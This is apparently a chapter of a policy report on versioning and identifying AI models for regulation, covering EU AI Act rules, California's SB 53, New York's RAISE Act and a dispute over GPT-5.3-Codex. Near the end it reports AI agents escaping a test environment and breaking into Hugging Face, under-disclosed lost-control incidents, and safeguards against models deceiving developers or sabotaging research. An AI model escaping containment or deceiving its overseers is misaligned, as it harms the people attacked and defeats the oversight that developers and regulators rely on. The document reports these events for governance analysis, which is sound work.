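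Users also shouldn't have to read about every change. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses a clinician who has learned when to trust a diagnostic system and then finds that the same input gives a different output. The clinician needs to know about a change that affects this judgement, but has no time to read release notes during acute care. Ferrario and Hatherley propose tracking changes throughout and telling each group of users only about those that are relevant enough to them. Auditors and investigators would get the complete log.

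### How big was the change?

Fixing a typo in a system prompt and deleting an instruction to refuse bomb-making questions would each produce an entirely new hash. Comparing hashes shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations, so applying their definition requires a judgement about what is material. Under the Code of Practice, providers are the first to make that same judgement.

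A provider can at least tie that judgement to evidence by running the same tests on both configurations and publishing the scores beside their hashes. Even a version that is supposed to be equivalent needs its own tests, because a record of its origin does not show how well it performs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can certify that a quantized model with one hash came from a full model with another. In the paper's tests, a quantized copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4% on a general knowledge benchmark, against 58.9% for the unquantized model, although the two also differed in how much text they could process at once.

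Developers could also put the size of a change into the version's name. Many software developers use semantic versioning, in which a version number has the form MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH. As *Software Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* (2019) explains, developers raise the first number for changes that are incompatible with programs that use the software, the second for compatible new functions, and the third for compatible bug fixes. A program built to work with version 1.2.3 should therefore work with 1.9.0, but may fail with 2.0.0.

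FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning* advises financial institutions to seek a clear versioning scheme and detailed release notes from their AI suppliers. ONNX, a standard file format for models, allows semantic versioning, but its rules for numbering models are only recommendations. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), a study of the largest site for sharing models, found that developers often choose major and minor version numbers arbitrarily.

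A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as compatible. *What Semantic Versioning Actually Means for AI Agents* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a hypothetical customer service agent that starts to label a piece of data "current_state" instead of "status" after a model update. Other programs can no longer find the data and orders fall, but the agent's version number stays the same because nobody has changed the agent itself. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers base version numbers on behavioural fingerprints, compact records of how a model performs across a set of tasks. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, object that this assumes control over the model's versions, which customers of a hosted service don't have. In their small trial, with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models, database and login code held up well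 from model to model, while tasks requiring a strict data format often broke. The same update could therefore be a patch for a customer generating login code but a major change for one who relies on a strict data format.

Semantic versioning doesn't measure what a regulator needs to know, because the first number goes up when an update stops existing programs from working. DeepSeek moved deepseek-chat from V2.5 to V3 without changing the API, so a new model family could count as a minor release under the usual rules. So could a model that had become much better at hacking. A safety version number would need its own rules, perhaps raising the first number whenever a model crosses a set score on a dangerous-capability test. The provider would still need the hash, since two different files can be given the same number by mistake.

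### Trade secrets and staged rollouts

Companies have good reasons to keep their weights, prompts and filters secret, but they can publish a hash of a file without revealing its contents. Nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from 64 characters. Schnabl and colleagues rely on this to link an audit result to a model without showing the auditor its weights.

A short text such as a system prompt needs more care. Someone with a leaked copy could hash it to confirm it was genuine, or try likely variations until one matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it and giving that string only to the regulator. The log would still reveal when the provider had changed its filters, which might help a competitor or an attacker, so the regulator could keep the five separate hashes confidential and publish only the composite.

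A version rule can fairly easily accommodate staged rollouts, in which a company gives an update to a small share of users first and watches for problems. The company already has to know who received which version to interpret the results. For this reason, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers who build AI agents to tie changes in quality to specific versions. A version rule would require the company to attach the version's identifier to each answer and keep the record.

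Testing the variants is harder. With eight configurations running, an evaluator could test the original and then each of the three changes separately, which takes four tests instead of eight but misses problems that arise only when changes are combined. For example, a more permissive prompt may be harmless with the old filter, and a weaker filter may be harmless with the old prompt, but the two together may let dangerous answers through. However, requiring approval for every variant would push companies towards releasing updates to everyone at once, so any fault would reach more people.

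### Models that keep learning

Duties attached to an exact version work best when the model stays fixed after release, as most do. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a leading model's weights when they deploy it, and that this is good for now. If the model updated after every piece of feedback, malicious users could teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

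Some companies already update much faster than DeepSeek does. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company trains its coding model on people's actual use of it, with a new checkpoint every five hours. That pace would produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year. Each is still a finished file that Cursor can hash, so identifying them is easy. But by the end of a week-long evaluation, the version tested would be more than 30 checkpoints behind the latest one.

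In true continual learning, the model would change during use, with no finished file to test. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) said that no lab had yet released a general-purpose model with this ability. Research has since moved closer. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes work by Fan and colleagues on a model with 27 billion parameters that adjusts its own weights. They tested it by giving it a broken version, which it repaired.

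Wilf-Townsend points out that if each user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users. Suppose a million people each had a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model that changed daily. Storing a 32-byte hash of every copy each day would take only about 12 gigabytes a year. But archiving the full weights of every copy for a single day would take 54,000 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Storing only each copy's differences from a common base could reduce this greatly.

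Storage is the smaller problem, because an exact identifier is of limited use if nobody has tested the copy it identifies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts today's testing of a frozen coding assistant with a process that merges deployment and training. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model that slowly gains dangerous biological skills from ordinary work in a pharmaceutical company. An audit before release would have found nothing wrong, and the change could happen without the company or the developer intending it.

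Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might monitor individual copies continuously, with some loss of privacy, or regulate how developers allow their models to change. Under the second approach, a regulator could assess and hash the starting checkpoint, the learning procedure and the limits on that procedure. The developer would then retest samples of the copies and log the identifier of each one tested. This is less strict than reviewing an exact version, since most copies would never be tested. But if one of those copies caused harm, an investigator could establish which checkpoint it started from, what rules governed its learning and how far it had moved from any tested version.

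## The case for attaching duties to the deployed system

The argument for regulating the deployed system is that harm depends on the use, the users, and the prompts, tools and safeguards around the model, so a regulator should assess all of these together. The same weights can summarise meetings for one customer and rank job applicants for another. A hash can show which checkpoint a company is running, but not what the company uses it for.

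*AI Regulation is Moving from Models to Moments* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Whiteford, considers four uses of one model. If the model drafts an internal summary that an employee reviews, the legal questions mostly concern confidentiality and supplier contracts. If it ranks job applicants, employment and discrimination law may apply. Answering consumers' healthcare questions can raise privacy and professional licensing issues, and labelling rules can apply to making promotional videos. Two Colorado laws, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also regulate AI by how it is used. One covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. The other covers public chatbots and includes protections for children. A model could fall under both laws, one or neither, depending on the product it is used in.

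Whether a product is legal can also depend on its safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. A provider that did not intend its system for this purpose breaks the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards that the regulation suggests include training a model to refuse, which changes the weights, but also output filters and abuse detection, which do not. The same image model could therefore be legal in one company's product and illegal in another's.

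A rule for deployed systems is less useful when the danger arises before deployment, for example when someone steals the weights of an unreleased model.

### When a modified system becomes a new one

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which it identifies mainly by their intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes two groups of these systems. The first is systems for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, as part of a series that received support or input from CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

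Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For Annex III purposes other than biometrics, the provider does the assessment itself. Once a high-risk system is in use, the provider must monitor it.

The assessment also provides a baseline for judging later changes. The Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if it meets this test:

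not foreseen or planned in the first assessment AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose)

After a substantial change, a system legally counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. This exemption resembles the pre-approved change plans for medical devices.

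Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of a new high-risk system. Schnurr then describes four less certain cases:

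- The retailer uses the original tool for all its job vacancies.
- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts performance across demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

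The answers depend partly on how broadly the provider wrote its first assessment. A provider that tested its tool for every kind of retail job, and planned for annual retraining, could make the first two changes without a new assessment. But a provider that wrote a broad assessment and tested little could claim the right to do the same. Since most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, an authority might discover the lack of testing only after a complaint.

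Schnurr recommends leaving routine updates outside the rule so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. This would suit CERRE's corporate members. But Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, which would give those members more work. The check would address the gradual drift that the Code of Practice's "safe reference model" rule could allow.

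The test works less well for general-purpose assistants, which have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a chatbot's API becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a new purpose. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider when its personnel staff ask its ordinary assistant to compare a few candidates. If it does, many employers would become providers of high-risk AI without building anything, but if it doesn't, a company could rank every applicant this way without an assessment.

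AI agents create a further difficulty because they can take on tasks nobody specifically assigned. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that agents fit neither of the Act's main categories well and shift much of the risk to deployment choices. That is a reason to regulate deployments, but also not to rely on the purpose a provider wrote down beforehand.

### Whether two copies are the same system

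The Act has a test for whether a system is still the same after a change, but none for whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of two face-recognition systems that one vendor offers to two airports. They are equally accurate, but one is faster and much more expensive. The authorities buying them consider them the same system, while the vendor insists they are different.

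Ferrario uses an emergency triage tool to show how a single system changes over time. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the vendor retrains the tool overnight for about a month, while the hospital's own engineers make changes that the vendor does not oversee. The vendor says it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree. The vendor has also licensed the tool to twelve healthcare institutions. If one hospital's copy develops a fault, the shared trade name is a reason for the others to stop using theirs, but their copies may not have the fault.

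Under Ferrario's proposed test, two systems are the same if they have the same function and the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and meet those commitments equally well. The test also applies to one system at two points in time. The retrained triage tool has new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, so it would count as a new system unless the vendor had provided for these changes in advance.

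This test is more useful than comparing product names, but its result depends on how someone writes the commitments. The two airport systems may be different systems if speed is among the commitments, but they are the same if it is not. A vendor would want speed on the list to defend the higher price, but might leave it off to cover both products with one assessment. The test is also strict, since even an improvement creates a new system if it moves the system up a level.

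### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the article on registration, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until the new dates, so providers have practically nothing to register before then.

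The regulation also changed what some providers must disclose. A provider can decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the Commission wanted to stop requiring registration of these systems. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the political agreement restored the registration requirement. The final text keeps it but removes two items from the entry: a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and the list of EU countries where the system is available. The provider must still name the exemption it relies on and keep its full reasoning, which national authorities can request. However, a rejected job applicant who looks up the system will not find the reasons in its entry.

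Under a third change, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same "type and model" without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without a conformity assessment. If the tool is meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to keep old designs and to describe updates as minor. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool would count as a significant design change.

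### What existing registers record

The EU database will contain both high-risk Annex III systems and those that providers consider exempt, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*. *Regulator Interaction*, a guide by the compliance vendor Standard Intelligence, says providers of high-risk systems must enter information including the system's trade name, intended purpose, status and any additional "unambiguous reference" that would help to trace it.

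Other governments already run registers that cover AI. China requires companies to file details of algorithms that can influence public opinion, and publishes lists of approved generative AI services. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. Some governments publish records of the algorithms that public bodies use, and the United Kingdom has a standard template for these.

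| Register | What one entry describes | Underlying model and version | What forces an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database | A system under its trade name, with its purpose and status | No field for either, though the extra reference could include a version | A change to the registered information |
| China's algorithm and generative AI filings | An algorithm and the product that uses it, or a generative AI model and the company responsible | Model name in the generative AI lists; no separate version field | For algorithms, a change to the filed information, which the company must report within ten working days |
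| FDA list of AI-enabled devices | One authorisation of a device, with its date, company and submission number | Neither | A new authorisation, which adds a new entry |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | A tool that a public body uses, its purpose and how it works | Fields for both | Government guidance, with no statutory deadline |

Only the UK template includes both the model and its version. In China, a company that builds an app on an approved model must display the model's name and filing number, which links the app to the model. The FDA's list records decisions, so a manufacturer can change a device without changing its entry if the change does not need a new authorisation.

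A good template is of little use if public bodies do not fill it in. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records were online by January, although the standard was mandatory for central government departments. It is too early to judge the EU database, because the duties behind it have barely begun.

Even a complete entry can become outdated unnoticed if it identifies the model by an alias such as deepseek-chat. A version field needs a fixed identifier, and someone has to update it whenever the identifier changes.

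### How a permitted update can mislead users

Many updates that do not count as substantial modifications still affect people who have learned how the old version behaved. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for the problem that expert users can't say why the same input now gives a different output. Update opacity concerns the relation between two versions, unlike the familiar complaint that nobody can explain a particular output.

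Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of an imagined system that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or keep monitoring. After eight months, new scanner software changes the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly and the system stays within its assessed limits. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations for borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer.

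Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps under observation a patient who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient's condition worsens. The provider can show that it complied with the rules, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the system, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding which permitted updates users should hear about. The provider chooses n measurements of the system's behaviour and records them at time t:

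m(t) = (m₁(t), m₂(t), …, mₙ(t))

It then sorts the possible results into levels. A change of level calls for action such as corrective measures, a return to the old version or a new assessment. Within a level, the provider compares each update with the system as first deployed, at time t₀, and informs users if the difference exceeds a threshold ε:

Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε

The simplest choice for Δ is to add up the sizes of the changes. Suppose the stroke system's overall accuracy rises from 91% to 92%, the share of patients over 75 whom it recommends for transfer rises from 30% to 38%, and the share of patients who trigger an overnight alert rises from 12% to 15%:

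Δ = 1 + 8 + 3 = 12 percentage points

With a threshold of 10, the provider would have to inform users. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short notice on the doctor's screen with the date and the affected patients. The hospital would acknowledge the notice, which would help an investigator establish who knew what.

The result depends heavily on what the provider measures. If it had tracked only overall accuracy, Δ would have been 1, and the provider would not have notified the doctors. Comparing every update with the original also misses some large changes. Suppose the provider tracks only the transfer rate for patients over 75, and two updates move it from 30% to 38% and then to 22%. Each result is 8 points from the original, so neither update triggers a notice, even though the second lowers the rate by 16 points. The provider could catch such changes by also comparing each version with the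 previous one.

Ferrario and Hatherley leave the measurements and thresholds to be justified case by case, and they have not tested the notices with clinicians. Still, their rule covers cases that conformity assessment misses, in which a system remains legally the same but its users' past experience is no longer a good guide to its behavior.

### Identifiers for agents and individual sessions

A configuration identifier covers every copy running with the same parts, but those copies can behave differently. Two agents with identical weights and prompts may have different permissions or different conversations stored in memory. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving identifiers to individual instances of a system, such as one chat session, and making information about each instance available to the people dealing with it.

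Suppose a travel company's agent books 200 hotel rooms by mistake. The hotel needs to know which company is responsible for the agent and how to stop it. An investigator also needs the agent's configuration, since other agents with the same configuration may have the same fault. The investigator needs the session record too, because the cause may have been a message that only this agent received. The agent's identifier could link to all of this information. If the agent had delegated the booking to a second agent, the second agent's record would need to name the first.

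Otsuka and colleagues' proposal and the zero-trust framework both tie an agent's identity to hashes of its parts, so either could identify the configuration. The hashes would not distinguish two sessions running on the same parts, so the operator would have to add a number for each session. These numbers are easy to issue, but a permanent one would let websites track an agent, and therefore its user, from site to site. A new random number for each session would prevent this tracking if the operator kept the key that linked the numbers. A dishonest operator could leave the identifier off, so the scheme would work best where hotels, banks and other businesses refused to deal with unidentified agents.

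### One upstream change, thousands of systems

The main objection to regulating deployed systems is that a model developer can change thousands of them at once without their operators knowing. Suppose 3,000 registered hiring tools call the same model alias, and the developer points it to a new snapshot six times a year, about as often as DeepSeek did. If each tool's provider had to check whether every release was a substantial modification, that would mean 18,000 checks a year. Many providers would do none, because they wouldn't know the model had changed.

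The same thing can happen on a smaller scale inside one hospital. In another of Schnurr's examples, System A estimates patients' risk before surgery, and System C, from a different vendor, uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward afterwards. System A's vendor recalibrates it under a plan that its conformity assessment covers, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. If the update reduced the share of patients rated high-risk from 20% to 12%, a net 80 of every 1,000 patients would move to System C's less sensitive alarm setting, although nobody had changed System C. The new ratings might be more accurate, but System C's vendor tested its alarms with the old ones.

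Schnurr finds that the AI Act largely doesn't specify how companies along the supply chain should tell one another about changes. A company that modifies someone else's system doesn't appear to have a direct duty to inform the original provider. A developer that sells access through an API may have no practical way to find out what all its customers are building.

Regulation 2026/1744 partly fills this gap. The Act already required suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and assistance they would give the system's provider. The regulation adds AI models to the list of components and makes breaches punishable by fines. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that members of the European Parliament had sought these changes. The agreement must cover the information the provider needs to comply, which could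 include notice of updates, but the regulation does not mention notice specifically. A large customer might negotiate 30 days' warning and access to the old snapshot for comparison, while a small company that accepts a developer's standard terms may get only a public changelog.

Supervision is also divided between the AI Office and national authorities. When one company develops both the model and the system, the AI Office generally supervises both. When a start-up builds a hiring tool on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Office may therefore receive the developer's report on a model update while a national authority is responsible for the tools the update affects.

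Providers of the hiring tools can protect themselves by calling a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. They can then decide when to move to a new snapshot and can test the tool before they do. This works until the developer retires the old snapshot, when everyone using it has to move by the same date.

A register that recorded the exact model behind each system would help with both problems. An authority that learned of a faulty snapshot could find the 3,000 tools that used it and alert their providers. The providers would then have to warn private employers, because only public authorities have to register as users of a high-risk system, according to the Act's recitals on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the authority, providers and employers could not act before the damage was done unless the model's developer had first told someone about the change.

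## The case for attaching duties to the developer

A model's developer is usually the first to know about a change, and sometimes the only one. It also decides what to train, how to protect the weights and which versions to keep for its own staff. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced ("frontier") AI should cover the large companies that develop it rather than particular models or uses.

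This approach, called entity-based regulation, applies rules to companies based on their characteristics, such as spending. Its proponents' sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that the United States has five to ten companies at the frontier, so a regulator would have a short list of companies that did not grow with every model release.

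Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms as firms. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so drug law starts from the product. A hosted chatbot is more like a bank's product than a drug, since the provider can change it every day. The comparison fits downloadable weights less well, because a copy of DeepSeek-V3 on someone else's computer stays the same whatever DeepSeek does.

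### Risks outside any one model

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That month OpenAI released o1, which spends extra computation on reasoning before it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

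They also expect a model's total computation to be hard to count. Legislators would have to decide whether to include computation used for generating training data, for failed runs, or for an earlier model that helped to design the new one. States might decide differently, so one state's law could cover a model that another's left out. A threshold based on dangerous behaviour would avoid this problem, but it would give developers a reason not to look for that behaviour, since finding it would bring them under the law.

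Some risks do not belong to a single model. A foreign government could steal a training method from a careless developer and build its own model with it. Or a developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Separate assessments could pass both models even if the two together could do serious harm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses come too late for other risks, because a model's tendency to deceive forms during training and users have little chance of detecting it. Such rules can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think HB 1709, a Texas bill from early 2025, might require an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

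### Reporting without defining a new model

A disclosure law based on models has to define what counts as a new model. If every adjustment counts, developers will be filing constantly, but a narrower definition may miss important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying, including any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found and how it had tested for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. They conclude that the law would then not depend on where one model ends and another begins.

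This duty would cover unreleased models and changes made after training, both of which are hard to reach with laws whose obligations begin at release. If it had applied to DeepSeek, the company would have had to report a large gain from V3.1's thinking mode, even though V3.1 descends from an old base model.

The developer would still have to judge what counts as a substantial gain, much as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice judge what is material. This question is better to argue about than whether a model is new, because it directly concerns the danger. But a gain is a difference between two versions, so a regulator checking a company's claim that hacking ability has barely changed needs to know which two versions the company compared.

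A company might also try to stay below the threshold by spreading its spending across subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the manoeuvre would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier.

A $1 billion threshold could easily miss a smaller developer whose models are capable, popular and easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek, for example, used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, which would have cost about $5.6 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, though its whole research budget was larger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier.

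### California's mixed rule

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a compromise in which a model's characteristics determine whether the law covers a company, but the duties apply to the company's wider conduct. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is close to this.

The statute's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The V3 family's estimated training computation is 3.5% of California's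 threshold, so it would not make DeepSeek a frontier developer.

| Main duty under SB 53 | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a review at least once a year |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
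| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Whenever the company makes such a statement, unless it was reasonable and in good faith |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | At each release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model |

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human oversight.

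Of these four duties, only the transparency report depends on telling one version from another, and the statute does not define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't have to write a framework, so the law does not require them to set criteria for that decision. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this review does not extend to "substantially modified".

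It is also unclear what counts as modifying a model. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI *system*. A new system prompt or filter might therefore modify the "model" even if the weights stayed the same. The transparency report's required contents include the release date, languages and intended uses, but not an exact version identifier.

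OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code, contains no test for a substantial modification. Its rules for when to update reports on models covered by the EU AI Act are close to the Code's but give OpenAI more discretion. OpenAI can skip the six-month update if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed", whereas the Code's exception omits "materially" and also refers to propensities and affordances.

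California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This makes the developer's promises enforceable, but the developer chooses what to promise and can later weaken a promise if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

### New York's register of companies

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that lawmakers replaced much of the original text, including the definition of covered models, with California's. They had first planned to cover only models that also cost more than $100 million in computation. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, as in California, and these developers must publish a framework and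 follow it.

New York also adds a register. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists what the statement must contain: the company's identity and contact details, plus its ownership if it is privately or closely held. Large developers share the cost of running the scheme.

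This is a fairly pure form of entity-based regulation. The state will know whom to contact about an unreleased model, but the entries described would not help identify which version had caused a problem. That could change, since the Act gives rule-making power to a new office in the department, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The House's draft bill to override state laws on AI development could suspend much of what California and New York have enacted.

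A federal law on large developers might not settle the version question either. Anthropic's proposed law would apply only to the biggest companies, but would require them to update their system cards when models are "substantially modified", the phrase that California left undefined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's 2026 proposal for describing how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would define thresholds or measure risks.

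### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's approach had its first public test in February 2026, when OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not rated High. The two models performed about equally on two other hacking tests. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, but could not rule it out.

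The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company was confident it had complied. OpenAI argued that the framework requires these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had seen no evidence of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the requirement was clear.

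The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote in it that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

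Whether the framework required the safeguards matters because OpenAI described its monitoring of internal use as inadequate to support a formal case that internal deployment was safe. If the framework did require them, OpenAI's own account suggests that the company did not fully have them.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 no public ruling or penalty had followed. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system. The Midas Project's founder said the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy. That makes the February defence hard to use for the newer models, but it doesn't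 show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and does not mention SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

### When a company's duty depends on a version

In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor its experiments adequately, and that it publicly disclosed only 27 incidents of lost control although it had acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. A court could decide both points without identifying an exact model version. The same is largely true of rules on protecting whistleblowers, vetting staff and securing weights.

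The February dispute depends much more on versions, because OpenAI had promised safeguards based on each model's rating. An inspector who found a Codex model running inside the company would need to know whether it was 5.2 or 5.3 before deciding which safeguards applied.

The inspector would face the same problem with the test results, because some of the tests used versions other than the released model. Two outside testers, Irregular and Apollo Research, worked with "near-final" versions of GPT-5.3-Codex. Other testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking OpenAI's cyber monitor, but they paired it with earlier models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thought newer versions could change some of the results, but probably not by much. It may well be right, but a regulator could confirm this only by retesting the monitor with the released model.

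Even the company's promises have to be identified by version, because a court deciding whether a developer broke its framework has to establish which wording applied on the day of the release. The text in dispute was version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April of that year, and OpenAI explained what it had meant in a note in the new model's system card.

### Requiring a published model spec

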